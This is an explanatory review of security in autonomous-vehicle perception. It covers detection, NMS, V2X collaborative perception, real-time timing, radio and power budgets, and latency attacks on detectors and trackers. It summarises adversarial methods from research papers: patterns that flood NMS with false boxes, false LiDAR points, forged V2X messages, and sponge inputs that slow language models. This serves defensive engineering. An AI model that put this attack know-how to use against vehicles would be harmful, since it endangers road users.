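# Protecting real-time perception in autonomous vehicles within latency, bandwidth and power limits

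## How an automated vehicle perceives and what an attacker can change

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers do some or all of the driving. Many times a second, a chain of programs called the perception pipeline turns data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with infrared laser pulses) into a list of nearby cars, pedestrians and other objects. A planner uses the list to choose a path and speed, and a controller turns the choice into steering, braking and acceleration.

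This list is normally the planner's only information about the road. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, points out that each module depends on the correctness of the one before it, so an early error can end in sudden braking or a collision. An attacker can therefore disrupt the driving by disrupting perception. Researchers have proposed many defences, but each needs computing time, electrical power or radio capacity, which perception also uses.

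### From sensor data to a list of objects

*To New Beginnings* (2025), a survey of vehicle software, describes today's perception as mainly a one-way chain of self-contained modules. (Some newer systems instead use a single network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path.) One camera frame and one LiDAR sweep can show what the modules do.

The camera frame is a grid of coloured pixels. A neural network passes it through many layers of filters. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones to larger patterns such as a wheel or a torso. This step, called feature extraction, produces a feature map, which is a coarser grid in which each cell holds a row of numbers describing one part of the image. The last layers use these numbers to compute candidate boxes, each consisting of a rectangle in the image, a label such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

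The LiDAR sweep arrives as a point cloud, a list of the positions where laser pulses hit something. A vehicle with several LiDAR units can merge their sweeps first, as the race car in *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) does. The points are irregularly spaced, so PointPillars, a common detector, sorts them into a grid of vertical columns. *CoSDH* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses columns 0.4 metres wide with at most 32 points in each. The remaining steps resemble those for the camera, except that the feature map shows the road from above and each candidate box needs seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its heading.

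Neighbouring cells of the feature map respond to the same car, so the detector produces several boxes for it. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It relies on a measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

For example, three boxes in a single lane might each be 4 metres long and 2 metres wide when seen from above. Box A covers metres 0 to 4 and has a score of 0.9. Box B covers metres 1 to 5 and scores 0.8, and box C covers metres 3 to 7 and scores 0.7. A and B share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so their IoU is 0.6. A and C share 2 and together cover 14, so their IoU is 0.14. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, A, and deletes every box whose IoU with A exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.15, the default in a widely used code base for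 collaborative detection, NMS deletes B and keeps C, so the output is two cars.

If A and B swap scores, NMS starts with B, whose IoU with C is 4/12, or 0.33, and deletes both other boxes, leaving one car in the output. Changing the two scores by 0.1 each has removed an object from the list without moving any box.

The amount of work NMS does also depends on the boxes. If no box deletes another, NMS compares every pair, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n boxes. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 19 to 47 candidate boxes per ordinary frame across four detectors. Forty-seven boxes require at most 1,081 comparisons. The same code base allows up to 1,000 boxes by default, which would require at most 499,500. The convolutional layers that compute the boxes do a fixed amount of arithmetic whatever the scene contains, so some attacks that aim to delay perception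 target NMS instead.

The surviving boxes describe one instant. To learn how objects move, most modular systems use tracking by detection, in which a tracker matches the boxes in each new frame to the objects it is already following and gives each object a lasting identifier. The LiDAR-based pipeline in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this with a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its last position and speed and then corrects the prediction with the new box. A tracker can also compensate for the delay between measurement and detection, as the one in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) does.

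Tracking affects the consequences of a detection error. A false box in a single frame often has no effect, because a tracker usually confirms an object only after further matching boxes. A false box in most frames is worse, since the tracker fills the gaps. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, describe an attack using false LiDAR points. Making a car appear within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR is difficult. A false moving car at medium distance is more feasible, and once the tracker has given it a course, the prediction module can extend that course into the vehicle's path, which makes the planner brake hard. This sequence comes from reasoning about the modules rather than a road test, but it shows why the detector's output alone is a poor guide to danger.

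The planner cannot easily correct such an error. Modules tend to pass on only compact descriptions such as position and velocity, as *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes, so the planner does not receive the pixels and laser points that might have cast doubt on those descriptions.

### Scoring a detector

Nearly every claim about how much a defence reduces detection accuracy is based on average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a hand-labelled object of the same class reaches a set threshold, and each object can match only one box. The scorer sorts all boxes by confidence and goes down the list, recording precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is precision averaged over the range of recall.

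Suppose a scene contains two cars and the detector outputs three boxes, of which only the first and third are correct. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car and 2/3 when it finds the second, so AP is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 83 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve in slightly different ways. The number in AP@0.5 or AP@0.7 is the IoU threshold, and the higher threshold requires a more accurate position. mAP is the mean AP over object classes.

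The score omits two factors that matter for safety. It counts a parked car far down the street as much as a pedestrian in front of the bumper. It also gives a correct box the same credit whether it took 30 milliseconds or three seconds to compute, unless the test replays the delay.

### Sharing perception by radio

Even a perfect detector misses a child hidden behind a parked van. V2X, radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or networks, can help if another participant has a clear view. In collaborative perception, the ego vehicle (the one whose perception is under discussion) combines data from other participants with its own. In *SimBEV2X*, Mehr, Gohari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of collaborative perception by what the participants send.

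In early fusion, the other participants send raw sensor data, and the ego vehicle runs its detector on the combined point cloud or images. In intermediate fusion, they send feature maps, which the ego vehicle merges with its own before computing boxes. All participants then need the same feature-extraction network, because a network can use only the kind of feature map it was trained on. In late fusion, they send detected objects, mostly as boxes, so each participant can use any manufacturer's detector.

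*Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) estimates that sending only detected objects takes about 3.5 kilobytes a second for one sender at ten frames a second. *SGCP* (2026) reports that raw data needs more than 100 megabits a second (Mbps) per link. Xu and colleagues assume that a common vehicle radio has a capacity of 27 Mbps, shared among all senders. They compared the levels of data sharing on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and DAIR-V2X, recorded on real roads in China, with bandwidths given per sender at ten frames a second.

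| What the sender transmits | OPV2V: Mbps | OPV2V: AP@0.7 | DAIR-V2X: Mbps | DAIR-V2X: AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 67.2 | 0 | 55.5 |
| Raw LiDAR points | 83.1 | 89.0 | 50.2 | 59.2 |
| Whole feature maps (V2X-ViT) | 2,640 | 89.9 | 1,920 | 57.6 |
| Selected, compressed features plus boxes (CoSDH) | 13.4 | 93.0 | 7.1 | 63.9 |
| Finished boxes | 0.2 | 87.2 | 0.2 | 50.5 |

Textbook accounts say that sharing features takes less bandwidth than sharing raw sensor data and more than sharing detected objects. For LiDAR, this is true only after compression, because the full feature maps here are about thirty times larger than the point clouds they came from. Camera feature maps can be smaller than the original images. In *BEVCooper* (2025), an image averages 2.46 megabytes and a feature map 512 kilobytes.

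The bottom row shows that sharing finished boxes brings most of the benefit in simulation for almost no bandwidth, but on real roads it leaves the ego vehicle worse off than no sharing at all. Xu and colleagues trace this to NMS. The simple method puts every vehicle's boxes through one NMS step, where a badly placed box from a neighbour can outscore and delete the ego vehicle's better one. At the looser threshold of 0.5, the same boxes still help slightly (67.9 against 66.5), which suggests that many were roughly right but out of position. Sharing finished objects also scored lowest among the ways of sharing in *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), recorded at real intersections, with an mAP of 14.3 against 25.8 for raw data and 27.5 for the feature-sharing network V2X-ViT.

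All these figures assume that messages arrive without delay. In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) equipped three cars and a roadside unit with commercial C-V2X (cellular V2X) radios and measured how much data the channel could carry. With all four participants, CoSDH's mAP@0.5 fell from 73 on an unlimited network to 61 on the real one. The score of V2VNet, which shares 30 megabytes per frame, fell from 75 to 23, about what single cars in the same dataset scored with two standard LiDAR detectors. When *Fresh, Not Full* (2026) replayed CoSDH over these links, messages were about eight frames old when they were fused, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 11 metres.

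### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers classify harms by the property they damage, and one scene can illustrate each type. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van while a roadside unit sends its view of the crossing to an approaching car.

Integrity means the data and results are what they should be. It fails if someone removes the pedestrian's box from the message, so the car does not slow down. Availability means a result is there when the vehicle needs it. It fails if the box is correct but reaches the planner too late for braking to help. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read the data. It fails if an outsider copies the video and learns who crossed the road and when, even if the car stops in time.

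Wang and colleagues argue that jamming the radio only forces the ego vehicle to rely on its own sensors, which shortens its perception range but leaves the pipeline running. A received message that stalls the shared detector does more damage because it also holds up the bounding boxes from the vehicle's own sensors, which are produced in the same computation.

### Where an attacker can stand

Attackers need the least access when they change the scene itself. Someone with a printed sticker, a cardboard shape or a projector can work from the roadside without touching the car. Knowing the detector helps an attacker design the pattern, though Khan and colleagues found that attacks on cameras often do not need this knowledge. Results in the field are weaker than the most prominent figures suggest. Most of the 48 studies used recorded data or simulation, and only a subset included physical tests.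 Zhang and colleagues add that a printed pattern stays fixed while the camera's view of it changes as the car moves. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite earlier work in which attacks that defeated the detector more than 70% of the time could still fail to change the driving once tracking, planning and control were running. In their own tests, projected false lane lines pulled small research cars off course, but these cars had one camera and drove at 1 to 2 metres a second.

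An attacker can also send laser light, radio waves, sound or electromagnetic interference into the sensor itself. This requires specialised equipment within range, and studies of attacks on LiDAR and radar mostly assume that the attacker knows the target system in detail. Researchers have placed false points in the output of real LiDAR units, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the number of points and the usable angles are limited, and newer units include countermeasures such as timing checks.

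A network inside the car links the computers that handle sensors, brakes and steering. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) reports seven flaws in CAN XL, the newest version of a long-established standard for such networks. An attacker who already controls one computer on the network can intercept and replace messages or take another computer offline. The researchers confirmed the flaws on commercial hardware in a test setup that mimics a vehicle network. Few production cars use CAN XL yet, and the study does not show how an attacker would first get into the car's network.

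An attacker who can access the perception computer's memory is in a more powerful position. With sufficient privileges, code running there can read or rewrite the network's weights, its feature maps or the final bounding boxes. Nguyen and colleagues assumed access to the car's software and inserted code between the camera, the network and the motor controller. Their experiments on physical cars show what such an intruder can do, but provide little evidence of how hard it is to get in, especially since the cars kept the default settings of research equipment.

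Collaborative perception lets an attacker send false data from a vehicle with valid credentials. The attacker needs to control what one such vehicle transmits. A signature check confirms who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, so a false message from a legitimate sender passes. Wang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's network. They ran their attack on the computer of a real test vehicle but replayed the sensor data and radio messages from a simulated dataset, so the demonstration tested the computation but not the radio link.

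Finally, some designs send frames or feature maps to a roadside or data-centre server for processing. The server's operator, or anyone who breaks into it, can read the data it receives and alter the results it returns without approaching the car. Neither survey offers hardware evidence of attacks from this position. Khan and colleagues catalogue patches, objects and false signals, while Zhang and colleagues exclude network attacks on connected vehicles.

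### Faults that look like attacks

Dried mud on a camera lens and a pattern designed to hide a pedestrian can produce the same object list, with no box where the pedestrian stands. A program that reads only that list cannot tell which one caused the error. The lowest grade on Zhang and colleagues' scale of attack intensity includes errors indistinguishable from ordinary faults.

Other evidence narrows the possible causes. Mud on the camera covers the same pixels when the car turns, whereas a pattern on a wall moves through the picture with the wall. The LiDAR may still return points from the pedestrian. But the sensors can't show whether someone threw the mud on purpose.

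Nguyen and colleagues looked for signatures of attacks in the car's behaviour instead, recording steering, processing time and frame rate under five kinds of attack. The signatures differed between attacks, but some could equally come from a fault. Projected lane lines changed the steering and left processing time normal, as a badly erased road marking might. Deliberate delays lowered the frame rate, as an overheating processor would. One signature partly reflects the experimental setup. An attack that adjusts pixels over many steps slowed the car's processing because the attack code ran on the car's own computer. An attacker who prepared the pixels elsewhere would not cause this slowdown.

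The cause of a perception error matters a great deal when engineers calculate how safe a design is, even though it hardly matters in the second before a collision, when the car has to slow down regardless. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each report a nonexistent car in one frame out of a thousand. If the errors are independent, both occur in the same frame once in a million frames, and requiring the two sensors to agree removes almost all false detections. Fog makes the errors less independent because it degrades both sensors together. An attacker can deliberately cause matching errors. Khan and colleagues simulated a combined infrared and LiDAR attack that placed the same false object in both sensors' data, and the agreement rule then made the object more credible than a detection by either sensor alone would have.

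## Time, bandwidth and energy budgets

Engineers give each part of perception a budget of time, radio capacity and electrical power. A defence must fit within what ordinary perception work leaves unused, on the slowest frames as well as typical ones.

### Why an average frame rate proves little

A deadline is the time by which a result must be ready to be useful, and slack is the time left before the deadline once the normal work has finished. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) gives typical values from Autoware, an open-source driving system. The programs that work out the car's position have a deadline of 20 milliseconds (ms). One timer triggers detection and tracking every 100 ms, and another triggers control every 30 ms.

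A detector whose average frame rate is higher than the camera's can still miss most of its deadlines. Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames a second and each result is due 33.3 ms after its frame arrives. The detector takes 20 ms on nine frames out of ten and 120 ms on the tenth, for an average of 30 ms, or 33 frames a second. The slow frame's result is 87 ms late, and the frames queuing behind it start late too. The detector makes up only 13.3 ms with each normal frame, so the next six results also miss their deadlines, which makes seven late results out of ten.

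Tail latency is the latency of the slowest frames. Engineers often quote the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of frames do not exceed. At 30 frames a second, the remaining 1% is 1,080 frames an hour, and the percentile does not show how far they exceed it. Worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a task can take on given hardware. A set of tasks is schedulable if every task meets every deadline even when each one takes its WCET.

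If a task does the same work for every input, its worst-case execution time (WCET) can be calculated by counting clock cycles. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) does this for two steps of a camera network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can configure. One step needs 688,023 cycles, which take 3.44 ms at 200 million cycles a second. The other needs 4.7 ms of computing, but the chip also has to fetch data from memory, which brought the measured time to a median of 52.5 ms, and up to 88.7 ms when other programs were run to saturate the memory. A defence running alongside a detector could also slow the detector by competing for memory, even if it took none of the detector's processor time.

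Most vehicle computers run their networks on a graphics processor (GPU), where this kind of counting is impractical. Yano and Azumi argue that a single worst-case time for such a computer is too pessimistic to be useful, while the longest measured time plus a safety margin may still be too short. One alternative is to estimate the probability that a task exceeds a given time. Some results will still be late, so the car also needs a fallback such as an emergency stop.

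### Choosing which task runs first

When two tasks share a processor, the order in which they run can determine whether both finish on time. Under earliest-deadline-first scheduling, the processor always works on the unfinished task with the earliest deadline.

Suppose a camera detector needs 20 ms of work every 50 ms and a LiDAR detector needs 40 ms every 70 ms. Both start with a frame at time 0, and each must finish before its next frame arrives. Under a simple rule that always favours the more frequent task, the camera detector runs from 0 to 20 ms and the LiDAR detector from 20 to 50 ms, when the second camera frame interrupts it. The camera detector then runs until 70 ms, and the LiDAR detector misses its deadline with 10 ms of work left.

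Earliest-deadline-first scheduling instead lets the LiDAR detector continue at 50 ms, because its result is due at 70 ms and the second camera result is not due until 100 ms. The LiDAR detector finishes at 60 ms and the camera detector runs from 60 to 80 ms, so both meet their deadlines.

A classic result in scheduling theory gives the general condition. Add up each task's share of the processor:

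20/50 + 40/70 = 0.971

Earliest-deadline-first scheduling meets every deadline on one processor as long as this sum is at most 1. If the sum exceeds 1, no order of execution can meet them all. This example leaves room for about 1.4 ms of extra computation per camera frame. A defence that adds 2 ms per frame raises the sum to 1.011, so some deadlines will be missed, even though 2 ms is small compared with the 50 ms deadline.

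The result assumes that the times are worst cases, that the tasks do not wait for each other and that the processor can pause any task without overhead. The last assumption often fails on GPUs. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (Liu, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats GPU work as impossible to interrupt. If an urgent 5 ms job arrives just after a 40 ms job starts, the urgent job finishes about 45 ms after it arrives, even if its deadline is sooner.

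### A time budget for one camera frame

At 30 frames a second, perception has 33.3 ms per frame. A detector that takes 17 ms and a tracker that takes 3 ms leave 13.3 ms of slack. A defence that takes 10 ms fits, with 3.3 ms to spare.

Now suppose the detector's 99th percentile is 25 ms. On such a frame the three programs need 25 + 3 + 10 = 38 ms, and the result is 4.7 ms late. The next frame starts late, so even at the usual 30 ms it misses its deadline by 1.3 ms. At least 1% of frames are this slow, which is about 18 a minute. Without the defence, the same frames would have taken 28 ms and met the deadline. The defence can therefore cause late results even when it runs at its normal speed, and an attacker who slows the detector can use up all the slack.

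A car at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) travels 3 metres in 100 ms, but driving performance does not fall in proportion to delay. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports tests in which researchers added a fixed delay to networks that drive set routes. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the networks completed at least 91% of routes. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms, and at 200 ms the networks completed at most 8% of routes and collided on at least 83%. The delay at which driving fails depends on the speed and the controller, so 150 ms is not a general limit. A defence that adds 50 ms may do little harm to a system with little existing delay but cause failures in one that is already close to its limit.

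### Timing variation without an attacker

A 25 ms tail on a 17 ms detector is mild compared with recent measurements. Que and colleagues timed a small image-recognition network on several processors, in runs of up to 100,000 frames. The long runs repeated the same input, so the variation in timing came from the hardware and its supporting software.

| Processor and conditions | Longest time divided by median |
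|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPU, otherwise idle | 1.07 |
| The same GPU, shared with another program | 2.13 |
| KR260 FPGA board, reserved for the test | 1.5 |
| RTX 4090 consumer GPU, otherwise idle | 2.75 |
| Jetson Orin NX embedded computer, across power settings and repeated runs | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| L4 data-centre GPU, on a shared server | 23.6 |

The comparison favours the FPGA, which had no other work, while some GPUs were in shared servers and used a different number format. The FPGA's timing is predictable, but it needs about 1.3 seconds per frame for the full six-camera network, which is still too slow for driving. More generally, longer runs kept turning up slower frames, especially on the Orin, so a defence that meets its deadline in a test of a few thousand frames may miss it in an hour of driving.

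Some of the delay comes from the CPU that sends each job to the GPU. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) compared this arrangement with one in which the work stays on the GPU from frame to frame. In 50,000 timed runs, sending each job from the CPU caused occasional long delays, even with a CPU core reserved for the purpose, and these delays did not appear when the work stayed on the GPU. In a quieter test, the two arrangements had similar tail latencies.

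Standard remedies can backfire. When Que and colleagues gave real-time priority to the program that submits jobs to the FPGA, its slowest run time rose to as much as 4.1 times the median. Reserving a core for the program kept its slowest run time to 1.08 times the median under load.

The design of the network also affects how much running time varies. Que and colleagues compared two networks that save work by skipping empty space. The slowest frame took 1.11 times the median in the network that always examines a fixed number of points, and 2.75 times the median in the one whose workload depends on the input. The second network's running time had almost no correlation with the number of objects in the scene, so counting objects could not predict its slow frames. The number of objects does affect other stages. Yano and Azumi list it and the density of the point cloud among the main causes of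 timing variation in driving software.

Several networks sharing one GPU can perform much worse than any of them would alone. Liu and colleagues ran three, for detecting objects, detecting lanes and labelling every pixel, on an A10G, a data-centre GPU standing in for a vehicle's. Images arrived 30 times a second, and a combined result needed the output of all three networks. Each combined result took between 432 and 2,072 ms, and only 227 of 2,629 images produced one. The slowest network finished only those 227, so much of the problem was that the GPU could not run all three networks at that frame rate.

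Overload was only part of the cause. In a separate test, each network had its own GPU, yet combined results still took far longer than the variation in the individual networks could explain. The programs often processed images that had waited in a queue for 10 to 15 frames, or a third to half a second. Liu and colleagues then built a scheduler that skips less important frames and fills the gaps with predicted positions. It narrowed the range of delays to between 59 and 666 ms and produced combined results for 62.5% of images. A vehicle moving at 30 metres a second would still travel 20 metres during the longest delay.

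Driving software may also share its processor with the screens and assistants in the cabin. *Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) examined this sharing on a chip made of many small processing blocks. Under one scheduling policy, adding blocks cut tail latency from 130 to 30 ms for driving tasks and from 130 to 80 ms for cabin tasks. Sharing used the chip well under light loads, but under heavy loads the overhead of constantly reassigning blocks outweighed the benefit.

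### A correct result that arrives 1 ms late

A car at 30 metres a second travels only 3 centimetres in 1 ms, so a correct list of objects that arrives 1 ms after its deadline is still useful, although the definition above treats it as useless. Real-time engineers therefore distinguish hard deadlines, where any miss counts as a failure, from soft deadlines, where a late result only loses value.

The effect of a 1 ms delay depends on how the next program collects the result. Suppose a tracker reads new detections on a timer, every 100 ms. A detection that arrives 1 ms after one reading waits another 99 ms for the next. At 30 m/s, the vehicle travels 3 metres in those 100 ms, compared with 3 centimetres in the first 1 ms.

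Que and colleagues built a watchdog for late frames. If a result is not ready after 100 ms, the watchdog publishes the previous one, shifted to account for the car's movement and marked as out of date. They tested it on a stand-in workload of six small network runs per frame. In one test of 100,000 frames, 88 were late. The watchdog replaced 68 of these with old results. On the other 20, its timer fired a few milliseconds late and the fresh result got through, so timing noise determined whether the planner received new or old information on late frames.

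An old result cannot include a pedestrian who first appears in the late frame. But Que and colleagues estimate that the watchdog lowers the share of pedestrians detected by only about 0.003 percentage points, because so few frames are late. The estimate assumes that late frames are unrelated to what is in the scene, which is reasonable for random delays but fails if an attacker can delay the frame in which a pedestrian first appears.

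The pipeline doesn't have to discard the late result. It could publish the old list at the deadline and replace it 1 ms later, if the planner can accept an update between its regular cycles. Engineers still count the miss when they assess whether the system is schedulable, because the planner ran briefly without the new list.

### What the radio channel can carry

Data from other vehicles has to meet deadlines too, and a larger message takes longer to arrive. In the United States, the communications regulator (FCC) reserves 30 megahertz (MHz) of spectrum near 5.9 gigahertz for vehicle radio. According to *5.9 GHz Second Report and Order* (2025), a set of answers from the industry association 5GAA, users may combine the three 10 MHz channels, and the industry is deploying in the upper 20 MHz. All senders within range share this spectrum.

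Estimates of how much data the radio link can carry differ widely. *V2X-DSC* (2026) assumes 50 to 100 megabits a second (Mbps) for direct C-V2X links. Todisco, Andreani and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety*, give raw rates of 3 to 27 Mbps for ITS-G5, the Wi-Fi-based system common in Europe. The 27 Mbps that Xu and colleagues assumed is the top of that range, whereas *Demand- and Priority-Aware Adaptive Congestion Control for Heterogeneous V2X Service Requirements* (2026) uses a default of 6 Mbps in its simulations. For the newer 5G radios, Todisco and colleagues simulated a 20 MHz channel that carries at most 1,180 bytes in each time slot. A slot at these settings lasts half a millisecond, so all senders together can transmit at most 18.9 Mbps, and they reach that only if they fill every slot and no messages collide.

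Measured capacity is far lower. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a 59.5-kilobyte message took 298 ms, a rate of 1.6 Mbps. Their transfer times for larger messages imply rates between 0.6 and 2.2 Mbps. The radios followed an older cellular standard, so newer ones may do better. But *Fresh, Not Full* reports that no other dataset is known to record the throughput of C-V2X radios, so the more optimistic assumptions lack comparable field evidence.

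At 1.6 Mbps, the channel carries 20 kilobytes in 100 ms, shared by all senders. Lists of detected objects need a small fraction of that. Short messages also arrive quickly. *VALISENS* (2025) measured an average delay of 3 ms and a maximum of 5 ms at a test site in Dresden. The compressed feature maps that Wu and colleagues tested are too large for this channel, since three senders produce 178.5 kilobytes per frame.

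Sending more data can therefore make detection worse. In *Fresh, Not Full*, AP@0.7 fell by 3.8 points with one frame of delay and by 7.1 points with eight. The researchers also tested adding small updates to the delayed messages. Updates with 11.3% of the full message's data arrived one frame late and scored 5.4 points lower than updates with 6.1%, which arrived on time. The delay model counts only whole frames, so a few extra bytes can add a full 100 ms of delay. This exaggerates how sharp the cutoff is, though a receiver that fuses data once per frame would have a similar one.

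Other traffic reduces the capacity further. Todisco and colleagues simulated a congested motorway with 150 vehicles per kilometre, all sharing what they detected. When each vehicle sent every object ten times a second, reception fell faster with distance than in any other setting they tried. By contrast, *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026), which used recorded traffic, found that the channel was busy well under 10% of the time on average, even with a radio in every vehicle, and that congestion was local and brief. A defence that needs extra messages could still fail in a dense traffic jam.

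Security data already takes up part of each message. Todisco and colleagues allow 13 bytes for each object, 89 bytes for the usual security data and 231 bytes for the full certificate that a sender includes once a second. In a message limited to 400 bytes, the certificate reduces the number of objects that fit from about 20 to about 8.

### Power and driving range

A defence that needs an extra 20 watts for computing uses about 0.67 joules per frame at 30 frames a second. An electric car that uses 9 kilowatt-hours in an hour of driving draws 9,000 watts on average, so the defence adds about 0.2% to its power use. This would shorten a 300-kilometre range by less than one kilometre.

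Power figures for whole computers vary widely, and few come from independent measurements. Peltonen (2026), in *From Smarter to Hungrier*, measured a small driver-assistance setup in a laboratory. Its Jetson AGX Orin computer drew 31 watts when idle and 35 watts while reading and storing sensor data, and the whole setup, including LiDAR and cameras, drew 108 watts. The computer ran no neural networks, so these figures are a lower limit. For production hardware, Peltonen found only estimates from companies and industry observers, which were 70 to 150 watts for Tesla's computers in normal driving and 800 to 1,000 watts for computers with robotaxi-level features.

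Peltonen calculates that an extra 1,000 watts raises a car's energy consumption by about 5%, assuming it normally uses 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres. That figure applies at about 100 km/h. A computer's energy use depends on time, while a motor's depends mostly on distance, so at 50 km/h the same computer adds 10 to 13%. *EnergyShield* (Odema, Ferlez and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research that puts the loss of range at up to 15%, to argue for moving some of the computing off the vehicle. At 50 km/h, a loss that large would require about 1,600 watts of computing, so it is plausible only with computers that draw a great deal of power or in very slow traffic.

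By any of these figures, 20 watts hardly affects the range, but it affects the computer much more. Peltonen gives the Jetson AGX Orin's maximum power setting as 75 watts, so the defence would use more than a quarter of it. A processor that reaches its power or temperature limit slows down and can miss its deadlines. Que and colleagues gave each processor a deadline 10% above its own median time. An Orin NX slowed by heat missed 0.5% of its deadlines, while the FPGA missed 0.011%.

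## Attacks that make perception late

A latency attack is an input or message designed to slow perception, whether or not it also causes errors. It targets stages whose workload depends on the data arriving from the sensors or the radio, and it succeeds when it uses up the spare time before the deadline.

An attacker can also slow a system by flooding its network with thousands of messages, or with very large ones, but the receiver can respond by limiting how much it accepts from each sender. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that a latency attack doesn't need this volume. A single camera frame or V2X message of ordinary size can cause a great deal of extra work in the perception pipeline, so limits on the number and size of messages don't stop it.

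Unlike an attack that hides a pedestrian from the detector, a latency attack can leave every correct box in place, so a monitor that checks only detection accuracy may miss it. In practice, the false boxes that cause the delay usually make detection less accurate too. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), which describes a way to train detectors to withstand latency attacks, notes that these attacks reduce accuracy as well as speed.

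### Why extra boxes take extra time

*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides NMS on a graphics processor into four steps. The first discards candidate boxes with low confidence, which takes time proportional to the number of candidates. The second sorts the rest by score. The third computes the overlap of every pair of boxes, and the fourth uses these overlaps to delete duplicates. The time taken by the last two steps grows with the square of the number of candidates, so twice as many boxes take about four times as long.

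Because this method computes the overlaps before it deletes anything, even boxes that NMS later removes take up time. Chen and colleagues approximate the total as

NMS time ≈ s(C² + BC)

where C is the number of boxes that enter NMS, B is the number that leave it, and s depends on the hardware. B can never exceed C, so the number of surviving boxes can at most double the time. In their tests with artificial boxes, increasing the number that entered raised the time up to 20-fold. Ordinary scenes show none of this growth, because with few boxes the fixed overhead of starting the computation dominates.

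The detector's design limits how many candidates an attack can create. YOLOv5, from a widely used family of camera detectors, produces at most 25,200 candidates from a 640-by-640-pixel image, which makes 317 million pairs of candidates. YOLOv8 produces at most 8,400, which makes 35 million pairs, about a ninth as many. Attacks can come close to these limits. The supplement to *Overload* (2024) reports a median of 8,313 candidates for YOLOv8 under attack.

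The tracker compares each new detection with each stored track, so its work grows with the number of detections multiplied by the number of tracks. Stored tracks can accumulate because the tracker remembers an object for some time after losing sight of it, so that a pedestrian who walks behind a van keeps the same identity. In *SlowTrack*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) calculate that, in the worst case, if every frame brings D false detections that match no existing track and the tracker remembers lost objects for R frames, it can end up storing R × D tracks and making R × D² comparisons per frame.

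Suppose a tracker compares each detection with each stored track. An ordinary scene with 10 detections and 20 tracks takes 200 comparisons. With 100 false detections per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could store 3,000 tracks and make 300,000 comparisons per frame, 1,500 times as many. Real attacks cause fewer comparisons, because many trackers start a lasting track only after an object has appeared in several consecutive frames. But capping detections per frame does not by itself stop tracks from accumulating.

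### From language models to object detectors

The first well-known latency attacks on neural networks mainly affected language. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs that make a network use as much time and energy as possible. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, these inputs often increased time and energy use about 30-fold in language models, and one slowed an online translator's response from 1 millisecond (ms) to 6 seconds. A language model's workload varies with the length of the text it produces. The effect on image networks was much weaker. A later study measured at most about 3% more energy use in image classifiers and could not reproduce the original results.

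Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, first tried sponge examples on the YOLO network and failed. Some hardware can skip zeros inside a network, and sponge images work by reducing the number of those zeros, but most values inside YOLO were already nonzero. The team attacked NMS instead, computing a single faint pattern that would fill any frame it was added to with false boxes. Random noise of similar strength had no such effect.

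The pattern lengthened processing by 45%, while the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. In a video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 frames a second. Stronger versions were easier to notice because they preserved fewer of the original detections. One sent 19,200 candidates into NMS but preserved only 18% of those detections. Shapira and colleagues describe the worst-case complexity of NMS as factorial, which would make it grow far faster than the square of the number of candidates. But their analysis has each round remove just one box, which gives the n(n − 1)/2 comparisons described earlier.

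Chen and colleagues then dropped the goal of preserving the original detections and concentrated on raising the number of candidates. On a Jetson NX, an embedded computer, the small version of YOLOv5 took a median of 16.4 ms without the attack, and attacked images took 213 ms, about 13 times as long. An even smaller version went from 11.5 ms to about 127 ms. The attacker needed complete knowledge of the detector, which Chen and colleagues concede seems impractical in the real world.

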